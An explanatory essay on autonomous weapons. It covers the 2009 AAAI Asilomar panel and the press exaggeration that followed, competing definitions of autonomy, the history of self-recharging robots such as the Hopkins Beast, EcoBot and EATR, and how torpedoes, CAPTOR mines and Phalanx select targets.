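# Autonomous Weapons and Machine Target Selection: Early Semi-Autonomous Systems and the Case for New Limits

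## What was claimed in 2009, and what do the terms mean?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Some, such as landmines and the guns that shoot down missiles approaching a warship, have existed for decades. Newer ones include drones that search an area and attack what they find. For more than ten years, states have discussed these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. They disagree about whether international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, already covers these weapons well enough. Much of the argument concerns one step in an attack, the choice of a particular vehicle, missile or person as the target from everything the sensors have detected.

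The claim that machines had taken over target selection by 2009 combines two accounts of a meeting held that year, one from the organisers and one from a newspaper, and neither account supports it as it stands. Writers on the subject often repeat that the meeting, of AI researchers and other experts, noted that certain machines had reached a degree of "semi-autonomy": they could locate their own power supply, and armed ones could choose what to attack.

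### The panel and the newspaper

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, set up its Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired it. AAAI asked the panel to respond to fears about losing human control of intelligent machines, and to consider guidelines for research, and policies that might constrain "autonomous and semiautonomous systems". After months of email and telephone calls, members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

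In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), gave an interim account of its findings that August. They mentioned weapons once, in a remark about future systems. A subgroup on ethics and law had considered systems that "might one-day" make high-stakes decisions or merely advise people on them, and the chairs gave medical therapy and the targeting of weapons as examples. They did not mention robots that recharge themselves. They used the word "semi-autonomous" three times, but for computer systems in general and without defining it.

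*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, a front-page New York Times article by the reporter John Markoff (2009), had appeared earlier, in late July. It opened with Predator drones, unstoppable computer viruses, and a robot that could get through doors and plug itself into a wall socket when it needed power. Markoff wrote that people still controlled the Predators remotely, but that the drones came "close to a machine that can kill autonomously".

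The self-charging robot and the armed drone first appeared together in the opening paragraph of Markoff's New York Times article. Markoff did not attribute either example to the panel. The examples he credited to the scientists were medical systems that simulate empathy, and worms and viruses that had reached a "cockroach" stage of machine intelligence. He also reported that the researchers agreed that robots able to kill autonomously were "either already here or will be soon", which was a stronger claim than the chairs would write a few weeks later.

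The panel's own document does not say that machines chose targets. Some attendees had given interviews, and Markoff's line may well reflect what people said in the room. But his phrase "or will be soon" leaves open whether such robots existed yet, and the line names no weapon. The only weapon Markoff named had a human pilot. Later retellings left out both that phrase and the fact that the weapon had a pilot.

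The story was already becoming exaggerated by 5 August, when *Scientists Fear a Revolt by Killer Robots* (Arlidge, 2009) described a "secret meeting" of researchers worried enough to discuss limiting their own work. The meeting was private, but AAAI's page on the study names all 25 panel members and includes a group photograph from Asilomar.

### Loss of control and limits on research

The panel was much less alarmed than the headlines suggested. Horvitz and Selman reported overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and about any large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. They also recorded a shared sense that it would be valuable to do more research on how to understand and verify the range of behaviours of complex systems, to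 minimise surprises. The ethics subgroup had discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system did something damaging that nobody foresaw.

Some members were less calm. David McAllester chaired the focus group on pace and control. According to *The Singularity* (2009), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, McAllester thought that computers could out-think humans within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually. Another member, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, told Markoff that the meeting had made him want to be more outspoken. Mitchell was most troubled by the collection of personal data, and his concerns did not include weapons.

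Markoff reported that the group debated limits on research, and he mentioned work in a high-security laboratory as one possibility. The interim report proposes no limits, and the chairs' comparison with a 1975 meeting helps explain why. That year, molecular biologists who had halted some of their experiments met at Asilomar to discuss recombinant DNA, the new technique for moving genetic material between organisms. Horvitz and Selman borrowed the venue and the ideal of social responsibility, but said the two meetings were otherwise different. The biologists had faced a sudden and urgent development, they said, while AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", at a pace that its own researchers openly found somewhat disappointing.

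In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that members had seen a need for careful study but no high urgency, and had thought the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. A good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, which he attributed mainly to machine perception finally starting to work. For decades researchers had built methods for reasoning, search and planning on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the world. Selman said that Stanley, a robot car from 2005, drove around "blind". Once machines could see and hear a little, engineers could connect the older methods to real surroundings. This bears directly on weapons, since a machine cannot choose sensibly among objects it cannot tell apart.

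Selman also thought that AI researchers could agree to ban the development of autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technology would be much harder, because face recognition already existed and automated driving also needs autonomous systems. He saw more promise in safeguards, such as provable constraints on a system's behaviour or a separate AI module that monitors a running system.

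### Who selects the target

In September 2009, *Must Have Autonomous Combat Robots*, an article on the military news site StrategyPage, distinguished cruise missiles from drones that select their own targets, a distinction that coverage that summer had blurred. A cruise missile receives a target location, then flies off to find and destroy the target. People had lived with such missiles for decades, but a drone whose sensors find a target and whose software selects it for attack alarms them because they do not trust software.

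The difference is easier to see when an attack is broken into steps, and four are enough for most purposes. To detect is to register that something is there, and to identify is to work out what it is. To select is to choose that object or person, out of those detected, as the one to attack. To engage is to fire at or strike the target. Military planners use a longer list, and *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) adopts one common version: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. This version adds locating and following the target, and checking the result afterwards.

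With a guided missile, a human operator selects a target, such as one tank, and fires, and the missile steers itself to that target. A ship's defensive gun has to deal with missiles that may arrive too fast for sailors to approve each shot. In its automatic mode, the radar detects an incoming missile, the computer selects it and the gun fires, while the crew watches and can switch the system off. A loitering munition is an explosive drone that waits over an area until a target appears. Some versions send video to an operator, who picks the target. Others compare their sensor readings with a stored pattern, called the target profile, and dive on whatever matches.

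In weapons policy, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or target groups that a person has selected, even if it guides itself to them. A supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets while a person watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon selects and engages targets with nobody able to intervene. Many writers describe the human role in terms of a "loop", the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person in the loop has to act before the weapon can attack a given target, a person on the loop can only stop it, and a person out of the loop cannot intervene.

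| Weapon and mode | Who or what selects the target | Person's position | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided missile fired at one chosen tank | The operator, before launch | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| Ship's defensive gun in automatic mode | The gun's computer | On the loop | Supervised autonomous |
| Loitering munition with an operator choosing from video | The operator, during flight | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
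| Loitering munition matching a target profile, with no link to an operator | The munition's software | Out of the loop | Fully autonomous |

By this usage, the familiar claim about 2009 applies the wrong term. A weapon that independently chooses what to attack is autonomous, while the missile that a Predator's pilot aims at a chosen target is semi-autonomous.

The boundaries between these categories are unclear. If an operator may select a "target group", such as a convoy, and let the missile hit any truck in it, someone has to decide how large the group can be before the machine is really selecting the target. "Out of the loop" can also mislead, because people still write the target profile, choose the area and time, and launch the weapon.

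"Automatic" and "autonomous" are harder still to separate. In ordinary use, an automatic device gives a fixed response to a fixed trigger, as a landmine does when someone steps on it, whereas an autonomous one takes in more of its surroundings and has more possible responses. The ship's gun could be called either. Lundgren and Wood quote the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which found no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems, and they themselves treat autonomy as a matter of degree. They also warn of confusion because disciplines use the word differently. Philosophers and lawyers usually mean a free agent's capacity to make real choices, while engineers mean only that a machine carries out a task without someone directing it at that moment, which is the sense in which a gun's computer "selects" a missile.

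It makes little sense to call a whole machine autonomous, because a machine can do one task by itself and not another. The guided missile is autonomous in steering but not in target selection. A drone can fly its entire route by itself and still fire only when its pilot commands it. The robot that plugged itself into the wall had some energy autonomy, the ability to obtain its own power, but this doesn't show that any machine could pick a target. When a person and a machine share an attack, it matters which task the machine does. Lundgren and Wood compare two ways of dividing the work. Few difficulties arise if a person identifies a target and software then tracks it, but having software find the target and a person track it is much more fraught, even though the machine still does only one of the two tasks.

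### Why the definitions still differ

Most governments and campaigners who define autonomous weapons start from target selection. Lundgren and Wood call this the "standard" view and use the US Defense Department's wording as their model, under which the weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The ICRC, Human Rights Watch and a 2026 characterisation by a UN expert group use similar language. The standard view does not require artificial intelligence, so a purely mechanical weapon can qualify. It includes landmines, missile interceptors, and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

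Under what Lundgren and Wood call the "demanding" view, a system must meet a higher standard to count as autonomous. In 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The ministry has since softened the definition. In 2022 the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard defined an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, may also be able to change the rules by which it does so, and is intended to exert physical force against an object or a person.

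Whether the 2009 claim was already true depends on the definition. On the standard view, machines had been selecting targets for decades before the Asilomar meeting, and the researchers Markoff described could have dropped the words "or will be soon". On the British definition of 2017, it is doubtful that any such weapon existed even then.

Lundgren and Wood find fault with both views. The standard one is so broad that, read literally, it covers attack dogs and even human soldiers, who also select and engage targets. It might also cover a chatbot that picks out foreign internet users and posts propaganda at them. And because it refers to what a weapon *can* do, a strict reader could argue that a broken weapon falls outside the rules until someone repairs it. Lawyers argue over treaties in this way, so these objections matter even if they sound like quibbles.

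They have more objections to Taddeo and Blanchard's definition. It depends on the purpose of deployment, so an armed autonomous drone would stop being an autonomous weapon whenever its owner sent it only to look around, and a self-driving car would become one if an insurgent used it to ram a gate. It also requires physical force, which leaves out jamming and cyber-attacks. Their most serious objection is that defining autonomous weapons as weapons that rewrite their own rules in the field more or less defines them as illegal. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, Article 36 obliges states to review the legality of new weapons, and Article 51 prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective. A weapon that rewrites its own rules would probably fail both tests, because it could behave in ways that nobody has tested.

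That complaint is valid against any definition that requires learning in the field. It is less fair to Taddeo and Blanchard, whose definition makes changing rules optional. They strictly require only a change of internal states, which a fairly ordinary tracking computer undergoes when it switches from searching to following.

Lundgren and Wood propose a base definition that users can extend, rather than a single definition for every purpose. They define an autonomous weapon system as a machine-based weapon system that, if properly functioning, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. "Machine-based" excludes dogs and soldiers, and "if properly functioning" means that a broken weapon still counts. Users then add the details their purpose requires: which functions are autonomous and to what level, whether the designers meant the weapon to kill, whether it attacks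 people or only objects, whether it can move, and whether it works in a swarm. A rule for a ship's gun could specify a fixed defensive system that fires only at objects, and a rule for a loitering munition could specify versions that target people.

The scheme would help negotiators notice when they are talking about different weapons. It does not specify which weapons to restrict, and parts of it are unfinished. For instance, the template includes autonomy "of level n", but Lundgren and Wood leave the choice of scale to the user, and engineers have proposed several. Lundgren and Wood also ask the parties to be open about the political aims behind the definitions they favour. This may be the hardest part of the proposal to carry out, since by their own account some of those parties have spent years deliberately obscuring the terms.

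## How does a machine find its own power, and does that matter for weapons?

In July 2009, The New York Times pictured a self-charging robot, the PR2, which the Silicon Valley robotics company Willow Garage had demonstrated the month before. Robots had been plugging themselves in for almost fifty years by then, and the control loop had hardly changed. The machine measures its battery level, stops its task when the charge runs low, finds a power source, connects to it, and resumes work when the battery is full.

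Simple rules are enough to run this loop. In *Tanker Based Robot Recharging*, Zebrowski (2007) simulated a robot that carries energy to other robots in a hospital. Its program ranks three jobs: avoid obstacles, return to a charger if energy falls below a set minimum, and only then look for other robots to recharge. Once it has found a charger, it records its position as it moves so that it can retrace its path. The minimum has to cover the journey back with a margin. The robot also needs a higher level at which it stops charging, or it would leave the charger after a few seconds and soon have to return. The simulated chargers were squares on a floor plan that supplied unlimited energy. Real robots have more trouble finding a source and connecting to it.

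### The tortoises, the Beast and the PR2

William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, showed two small wheeled robots to the press in 1949 and called them tortoises. Each had one photocell, two motors and two vacuum tubes. Holland explains in *The first biologically inspired robots* that the photocell turned with the steering and scanned the room until it picked up a light. A moderate light stopped the scan and sent the tortoise towards it, while a very bright light made it veer away.

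Walter got the recharging behaviour from a quirk of the circuit. As the batteries ran down, the amplifiers became weaker, so a lamp that repelled a freshly charged tortoise no longer repelled a depleted one. The tortoise therefore needed no battery gauge and no instruction to go home. Walter put a 20-watt lamp and a charger inside a hutch. A tortoise with low batteries would drive in, the charger would cut off its motors until the batteries were full, and the lamp would then repel it. According to a 1957 book cited by Cyberneticzoo, a hobbyist history site, a relay released the tortoise once its batteries reached seven volts.

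The whole cycle probably never worked. Zebrowski writes that Walter demonstrated it, and a newsreel of the time had one tortoise running home to charge "automatically". But Holland found no record of a complete cycle, and thinks someone had almost certainly disabled the steering to get a straight run for the camera. Walter admitted that most of his tortoises, if left alone, would run out of energy on the way. The lamp eventually set fire to the hutch, and nobody fitted a charger to the replacement. Photographs of a tortoise finding its way into the hutch are good evidence that the search worked, but the evidence for recharging is poor.

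The first well-documented success was a robot from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory that became known as the Hopkins Beast. The laboratory's 1962 account, *The Mobile Automaton*, describes a machine that felt its way along corridor walls with a probe arm. Two switches on the arm kept contact with the wall, and two more responded to the outline of a socket's cover plate. When the battery fell to a set level, the robot stopped at the next socket it found and pushed in two prongs. If current flowed, it stayed until the meter showed enough charge. If the socket was dead, it withdrew the prongs and moved on to another.

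The Beast's behavior was determined entirely by seventeen on-off inputs and six on-off outputs. It once ran by itself for 21 hours, circling two halls and two connecting corridors and charging about 25 times from four sockets, or roughly every 50 minutes. It could use only sockets at one height, and it found them by bumping along until it met one. According to *Hopkins Beast* (Moravec, 1998), the engineers later added a photocell circuit that could spot a socket from a distance if the socket contrasted with the wall.

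The PR2 did the same job in a harder setting. Popular Science (2009) reported that earlier robots had opened doors or recharged themselves, but that the PR2 was the first to do both, crossing an office building to find an outlet. *Autonomous Door Opening and Plugging In with a Personal Robot* (Meeussen, Wise and colleagues, 2010) describes the method. The robot located the outlet with cameras and a laser scanner. It held its plug in its gripper, compared the positions of plug and socket in the camera image, and corrected its arm until the two lined up. Because both positions came from the same image, small errors in the arm's calibration mattered less. The arm also yielded slightly on contact, so a plug a little out of line could slide in instead of jamming.

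Those experiments used an early PR2 as Willow Garage had set it up around June 2009, and that exact hardware no longer exists. The team's simulation covers only the door-opening, so nobody can now repeat the plugging-in tests precisely. The PR2 and the Beast both depended on a building with mains electricity, which may not be available to a military vehicle in the field.

### Robots that gather fuel

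Outdoors, a robot may have to gather its fuel and also convert it into electricity. Researchers in Bristol tried this with slugs. According to the University of the West of England's *SlugBot* page, from about 2001, they chose slugs because they are slow, have no hard shell, and can number up to 200 per square metre in a wheat field. The robot had a 1.5-metre arm with a camera that worked under red light, in which slugs look bright and plants look dark. Stones look bright too, so the software drew a box around each bright patch and measured how much of the box the patch filled, because a stretched-out slug fills much less of its box than a round stone does.

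A robot that hunts moving food, such as slugs, needs a rule to distinguish it from objects like stones. That rule works like a target profile but serves a different purpose, so energy autonomy and target selection overlap in such a robot. The overlap is small because a rule for detecting slugs would not help a weapon tell soldiers from farmers.

SlugBot never ran on slugs. Its designers planned to keep the digester and generator in one place, because carrying them over soft ground would use too much energy. Robots would deliver slugs there and collect electricity. In the laboratory, the prototype could detect a plastic slug and, according to its designers, "almost" collect it. The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot* reports instead that the arm caught slugs perfectly well, but that the conversion equipment would never have produced enough energy.

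The Bristol group then turned to microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down food and pass electrons to an electrode. EcoBot-I ran on sugar water that the researchers injected. It crept towards a light in short bursts, stopping between them to recharge its capacitors, until its waste products poisoned the bacteria. EcoBot-II had no means of catching flies, so the team put one dead fly in each of its eight cells. *Energetically autonomous robots* (Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2006) reported a run of 12 days on dead flies.

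EcoBot-III, from 2010, did collect its food. It moved along a steel track in a closed arena between a supply of waste water and a supply of tap water, pumped what it took through an artificial gut into 48 fuel cells, and expelled the remains once a day. *EcoBot-III* (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, 2010) reports that it ran for seven days before a mechanical failure required someone to step in. The robot had no task besides feeding itself, and it extracted only about 1% of the energy in its food. The laboratory had laid the track and placed the food at the end of it, so the robot did not have to search for food as it would in open country. A later Bristol project, described in the University of Bristol's *A row-bot that loves dirty water*, aimed to take the same chemistry outdoors with a swimming robot that opens its mouth and rows forward to fill its stomach.

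### What EATR's makers designed and what they built

The Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR) was a much more ambitious project, a military vehicle that would cut plants and burn them for power. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, paid for a first stage. Robotic Technology Inc.'s *EATR* overview describes four parts: a control system with sensors, a robotic arm that could use a circular saw, an engine with a combustion chamber and a battery, and a robotic version of the Humvee, the US Army's standard light truck. The company hoped that the vehicle might one day come across a rubbish skip by chance, learn that skips contain paper and cardboard, and work out how to exploit them.

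The overview proposes no weapon. Most of the missions it lists are reconnaissance, but the list includes "target acquisition", which means finding targets for other forces to attack.

The demonstration DARPA funded was far more modest than the vision. The engine would power the sensors, the computers and the arm, but not drive the vehicle. The vehicle did not have to move at all, and the equipment might sit on a trailer. By July 2009, according to Renewable Carbon's *Peaceful Diet*, the engine company Cyclone Power Technologies had joined a small furnace to a steam generator and made enough steam for a 16-horsepower engine. Biodiesel Magazine reported that a demonstration was scheduled by April 2010, a prototype vehicle by April 2011, and an operational system in 2012 or 2013.

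In 2012 engineers were still trying to join the project's parts. *Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robots* (Zeilah, 2012), a master's thesis written with help from the company, reports that a laser scanner, a webcam and a robotic arm could identify and obtain plant matter from among several objects, though many of the trials used a tennis ball. A later status page, Robotic Technology Inc.'s *Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR) Project*, describes the work as "advancing toward" commercialisation. There is no public record of a finished EATR that gathered its own fuel and continued its mission on it.

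Most people wrongly remember EATR as a robot that would eat corpses. The summary line of Popular Science's *Cyclone Biomass Engine Takes Next Step in Powering DARPA’s EATR Bot* (2009) said the robot could feed off "grass, furniture, and dead bodies", and other outlets ran similar stories. The two companies replied within days. Their press release, carried by The Auto Channel as *Cyclone Power Technologies Responds to Rumors about "Flesh Eating" Military Robot* (2009), called the robot "strictly vegetarian". Semiconductor Digest's *Company* (2009) repeated the companies' list of fuels, which included twigs, grass clippings and wood chips, and raised the possibility that the affair was a marketing ploy.

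The companies had an obvious interest in denying the story, so the project's technical aims are better evidence. The overview required the robot to tell wood, grass and paper from rocks, metal and glass. Scientific American reported that the software was supposed to reject animal matter along with the rocks. The rumour probably grew out of the word "biomass", which can cover anything organic, and the overview made that misreading easier by adding "other organically-based energy sources". *Biomass-Fueled Robot to Chow Down On Veggies, Not People, Makers Insist*, another Scientific American report, pointed out that the machine was still only a proposal and that the hard part of the work had yet to be done.

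### How much fuel a machine needs

Gathering enough plants to power a machine is hard. Dry plants hold about 15 megajoules (MJ) of energy per kilogram. If the furnace, engine and generator together turn 10% of that into electricity, each kilogram yields 1.5 MJ. A machine that draws one kilowatt uses 3.6 MJ an hour, so it needs 3.6 ÷ 1.5 = 2.4 kg of dry plants an hour, or about 58 kg a day. It has to find, cut and load all of that, and keep it dry, since wet fuel wastes heat on boiling off water. Zeilah's design included a moisture monitor and a storage canister with a dehumidifier.

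EATR's makers made a similar estimate. According to Biodiesel Magazine, they estimated that the robot would need 3 to 12 pounds (1.4 to 5.4 kg) of dry vegetation per kilowatt-hour, which they expected to be enough for two to eight miles of driving. Eight miles looks optimistic for a vehicle as heavy as a Humvee, because an ordinary electric car covers only three or four miles on a kilowatt-hour. The same fuel would last more than 80 hours on standby, which implies a draw of about 12 watts. At that draw, and on the 10% assumption, one kilogram of dry plants would last about 33 hours.

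A solar-powered robot does not have to cut and burn fuel, but Robotic Technology Inc. said that solar power alone could not meet the needs of most ground vehicles. The US Naval Research Laboratory tried to work within that limit. In *Collaborative Autonomous Ground Vehicles Achieving Energy Independence*, Stroman, Swider-Lyons and colleagues (2015) described a "farmer" robot that unrolls solar panels, stores the energy in a 1,728 watt-hour (Wh) battery and shares it with two "worker" robots. They estimated how much energy the panels would collect in clear weather in Washington, DC, at the best and worst times of year. The energy left after running the farmer's own electronics day and night determines how long its battery takes to fill.

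| | Best time of year | Worst time of year |
|---|---|---|
| Energy collected per day | 1,723 Wh | 580 Wh |
| Left over if electronics draw 10 W | 1,483 Wh | 340 Wh |
| Days to fill the battery | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| Left over if electronics draw 20 W | 1,243 Wh | 100 Wh |
| Days to fill the battery | 1.4 | 17 |

An extra 10 watts of electronics more than triples the winter charging time. The researchers expected the group of robots to complete about one mission a week, and they judged the system suitable only for long missions. By the time they presented it in August 2015, they had shown a working panel mechanism but were still designing the ports the robots would use to share energy. A one-kilowatt machine would use up the energy from the farmer's best day of sunlight in 1 hour and 45 minutes.

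Solar power suits aircraft better because they can carry panels across long wings and fly above the clouds, though they have to store enough energy to stay up all night. DARPA's Vulture programme, which EATR's designers cited as their model, aimed to build an aircraft that could stay up for five years, but the agency gave up on building it. Airbus's Zephyr, a very light solar aircraft, stayed up for 64 days in 2022. Unlike an aircraft, a ground robot can stop and wait, which uses very little energy.

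### What energy adds to a weapon

The more energy a weapon has, the longer it can operate after launch. Whoever launches an autonomous weapon judges at that moment that the area, the target profile and the risk to civilians are acceptable. If a missile strikes within minutes, that judgement is still recent. If a weapon waits for a month, a truck that matches the profile may by then be carrying refugees, or a ceasefire may have begun.

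Suppose, for illustration, that each day brings a 5% chance of a change that would have made the commander refuse the attack. The chance that the original judgement is out of date after *t* days is then 1 − 0.95^*t*, which is about 0.2% after an hour, 30% after a week and 79% after 30 days. Real risks don't arrive at a steady rate, and a remote desert changes more slowly than a city under siege, but everywhere the chance grows with time. This is one reason some proposals for new rules would limit how long a weapon may operate.

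A long wait is much less worrying if someone keeps the judgement up to date. Endurance can help with this, since a drone with hours of power left gives its operator time to watch a building before deciding. But when a machine is short of energy, its designers have a reason to switch parts of it off. The Naval Research Laboratory planned to shut down everything on its farmer robot except a small watchdog circuit, which would wake the rest on a timer or at a radio signal. A weapon that saved power this way would send its operator no pictures for most of its wait, and the operator could recall it only if the receiver stayed on and the signal got through.

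Mines can wait a long time for a target without finding their own power. A simple anti-personnel landmine has no battery, yet it can kill decades after the war ends. Some sea mines use a little power to detect ships by sound. The US Navy's CAPTOR, which entered service in 1979, was a capsule moored in deep water that released a homing torpedo when it heard a submarine. It could wait for months, and no person chose which submarine it attacked.

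Governments have already limited how long some mines stay active, partly by letting them run out of energy. The CCW's 1996 Amended Protocol II covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Designers can meet the second requirement by making the mine depend on a battery that runs flat. A weapon that could recharge itself would lose that safeguard, which seems a stronger reason to worry about energy autonomy in weapons than anything in the EATR story.

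By 2025 both sides in Ukraine were also landing small explosive drones beside roads to wait for passing vehicles. Landing saves most of the battery, because hovering takes hundreds of watts while a camera and a radio need only a few. An operator usually watches the video, often through a fibre-optic cable, and decides when to take off and what to hit, which makes the weapon semi-autonomous however long it waits.

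Machines can also recharge in the field, at least in trials. In 2024, engineers at the University of Southern Denmark demonstrated an unarmed drone that finds a power line, clamps onto the cable, charges from its magnetic field and takes off again. It repeated this cycle for several hours without help.

No weapon in service is publicly known to both recharge itself and select its own targets. One could exist in secret, but for many purposes a designer would have little reason to build it because a battery would be enough. A weapon that draws one watt while it waits uses 720 watt-hours in 30 days, less than half of what the Navy's farmer robot could store in its battery.

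## How does a weapon select a target without a person?

A weapon that waits for a month on a small battery must still distinguish its target from everything else that passes. Engineers give it a sensor, a stored target profile, and a rule for what happens when a reading fits the profile. The rule can be very simple, and in a pressure mine a spring carries it out.

*Target profiles* (2020), a paper by the British group Article 36, contrasts two ways of applying force. An artillery crew picks a place and a time, and the shell hits whatever is there. With a sensor-driven weapon, the commander describes a kind of thing, and the place and time of the explosion depend on where and when something of that kind appears. A position paper from the ICRC (2026) concludes that the user therefore cannot know in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

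### From a sensor reading to an attack

The sensor produces raw readings, such as the loudness of a sound, the strength of a radar echo or the brightness of each point in an image. Software searches the readings for something that stands out from the background and treats it as an object. It measures the object's features, such as its speed, its height or the pitch of its engine noise, and compares them with the profile. If several objects match, it ranks them by rules people wrote beforehand. Then the weapon either fires or prompts an operator for permission.

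*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found 154 military systems that automated some part of targeting. In 50 of them, the software only advised an operator, who decided whether to fire. Another 49 could attack without an operator's direct involvement, and most of those protected ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles. For 31 more, public sources did not show whether the system could fire by itself, and nearly all of the remaining 24 were unarmed. The survey left out missiles and torpedoes because there were too many to catalogue, so its totals probably understate how common machine selection was.

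Automatic target recognition software checks whether a sensor reading matches a stored template. According to SIPRI, it dates from the 1970s and still worked on the same principle in 2017. Most systems could recognise only large, distinctive military objects. They picked out tanks by shape and height, missiles by speed or radio emissions, and submarines by sound. Bad weather or a cluttered background sharply increased the number of false detections.

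A profile never fits the intended targets exactly. Article 36 gives the example of an anti-personnel mine that explodes under more than 10 kg. It is meant for soldiers, but a child weighs enough to set it off, and so do many dogs. An anti-vehicle mine set to 150 kg excludes people on foot, but a bus will set it off just as an army lorry will. If designers narrow the profile, the weapon will miss some of its intended targets, and if they loosen it, more bystanders will match. A commander therefore needs to know what else fits the profile. A weapon that attacks anything with the heat of a vehicle engine may be acceptable in an empty desert but disastrous on a road that civilians use.

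In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, divides target selection between operator and machine. In Sari's account, people choose the category of target, approve the profile that represents it, set the search area, decide how certain a match must be, and write the rules for choosing among several matches. The machine searches the area, judges whether a particular object belongs to the category, and picks which object to strike. Sari concludes that selection is never fully automated, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon.

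An officer who approves "armoured vehicles in this valley" as targets has not approved an attack on any particular vehicle, and may not know whether any are there. The machine chooses which vehicle to attack, and so determines who dies. It has fresher information about the valley than the officer had, but far less about the war in general.

### Torpedoes and mines that detect sound

Homing torpedoes used this kind of target selection as early as 1943. Allied aircraft began dropping the American Mark 24, nicknamed FIDO, on diving submarines that May. It had four hydrophones, or underwater microphones, spaced around its body. A circuit compared the loudness on opposite sides and steered the torpedo towards the louder side. In September, German submarines began firing a homing torpedo, the T5, at warships escorting convoys.

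The target profile in these torpedoes was little more than "propeller noise, loud enough to follow". The crew chose when and where to release the torpedo, usually because they had found a particular vessel, and the torpedo then steered towards the propeller noise it detected. If only one ship was nearby, that was the ship the crew had chosen. But if a louder ship was also nearby, the torpedo might turn towards it instead, in which case the machine had in effect selected the target.

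The submarine that fired a T5 also made propeller noise, so the torpedo could home on it. German designers made the torpedo run straight for about 400 metres before it began to home, and the navy told crews to dive deep and go quiet after firing. The designers could not put "enemy" into the target profile, so they and the navy tried to ensure that only an enemy would fit it. Commanders have relied on the same method with almost every weapon of this kind since.

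The CAPTOR mine could detect and attack a submarine without a crew finding it first. Its electronics picked up the sounds of passing vessels and filtered out surface ships. When a sound fitted the profile of a submarine, the mine switched to active sonar, sending out pulses and timing the echoes to measure the submarine's distance. If the submarine came close enough, the mine released its torpedo. The navy had set the location, the period of operation and the class of target in advance, but the mine determined whether a given sound came from a submarine and when to attack. Public descriptions mention no means of telling an American submarine from a Soviet one, so whoever laid the mines would have had to keep friendly submarines away.

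Writers disagree about whether mines select targets. Sari excludes ordinary mines because they typically react to whatever sets them off, without applying criteria to tell one thing from another. Article 36 includes them because it considers a weight threshold a target profile too. CAPTOR is hard to place in Sari's scheme. It waited passively, as mines do, but it rejected most of what it detected and attacked one class of vessel, which seems enough to count as selection.

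### How Phalanx ranks threats

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that has defended American warships since 1980. It is their last layer of defence against missiles. According to the U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021), the gun automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages threats, then assesses whether it has destroyed them.

The evaluation uses the radar track, a record of an object's position over time. SIPRI describes three tests: whether the object is getting closer, whether it will hit the ship if it continues on its predicted path, and whether its speed is within set limits. Sailors can adjust the speed limits by hand, and the gun does not engage anything outside them.

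When several objects pass, defensive guns of this type generally engage the most imminent threat first, which is not always the nearest. Suppose one missile is 4 km away and closing at 300 metres per second, while another is 6 km away and closing at 700. The first would arrive in about 13 seconds and the second in less than 9, so the gun should engage the more distant missile first. A person could do this calculation, but not reliably for several missiles at once with 9 seconds left.

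None of the three tests checks what the object is or whom it belongs to. Many longer-range air defences send out a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but SIPRI notes that this equipment is uncommon on close-in guns. Phalanx relies instead on the fact that very few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile. This works well on the open sea, provided that friendly pilots stay off such a path and a crew watches the gun and can stop it.

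Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, also assesses whether a rocket is worth intercepting. It predicts where the rocket will land, and if the rocket threatens no one, it can advise the crew to save the interceptor.

Britain has resisted using the word "select" for such systems, in line with the demanding view of autonomy. In 2018, as Sari recounts, the British government suggested that Phalanx can detect a target from parameters set by its controller, but cannot both detect and select one through its own reasoning.

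### Locking on before launch or after it

A guided missile "locks on" when its seeker, the sensor in its nose, begins to track a particular object. If the missile locks on before launch, the operator can check that the seeker is tracking the intended target and then fire. The missile does not select between objects unless it loses track of the first one.

A missile that locks on after launch flies towards the target's expected position and searches for the target there. Armed forces use this method when the target is beyond the seeker's range or behind a hill. Locking on after launch does not by itself mean that the machine selects the target. According to Sari, the United States has told other governments that the operator of such a weapon generally has a target in mind and expects the weapon to find it.

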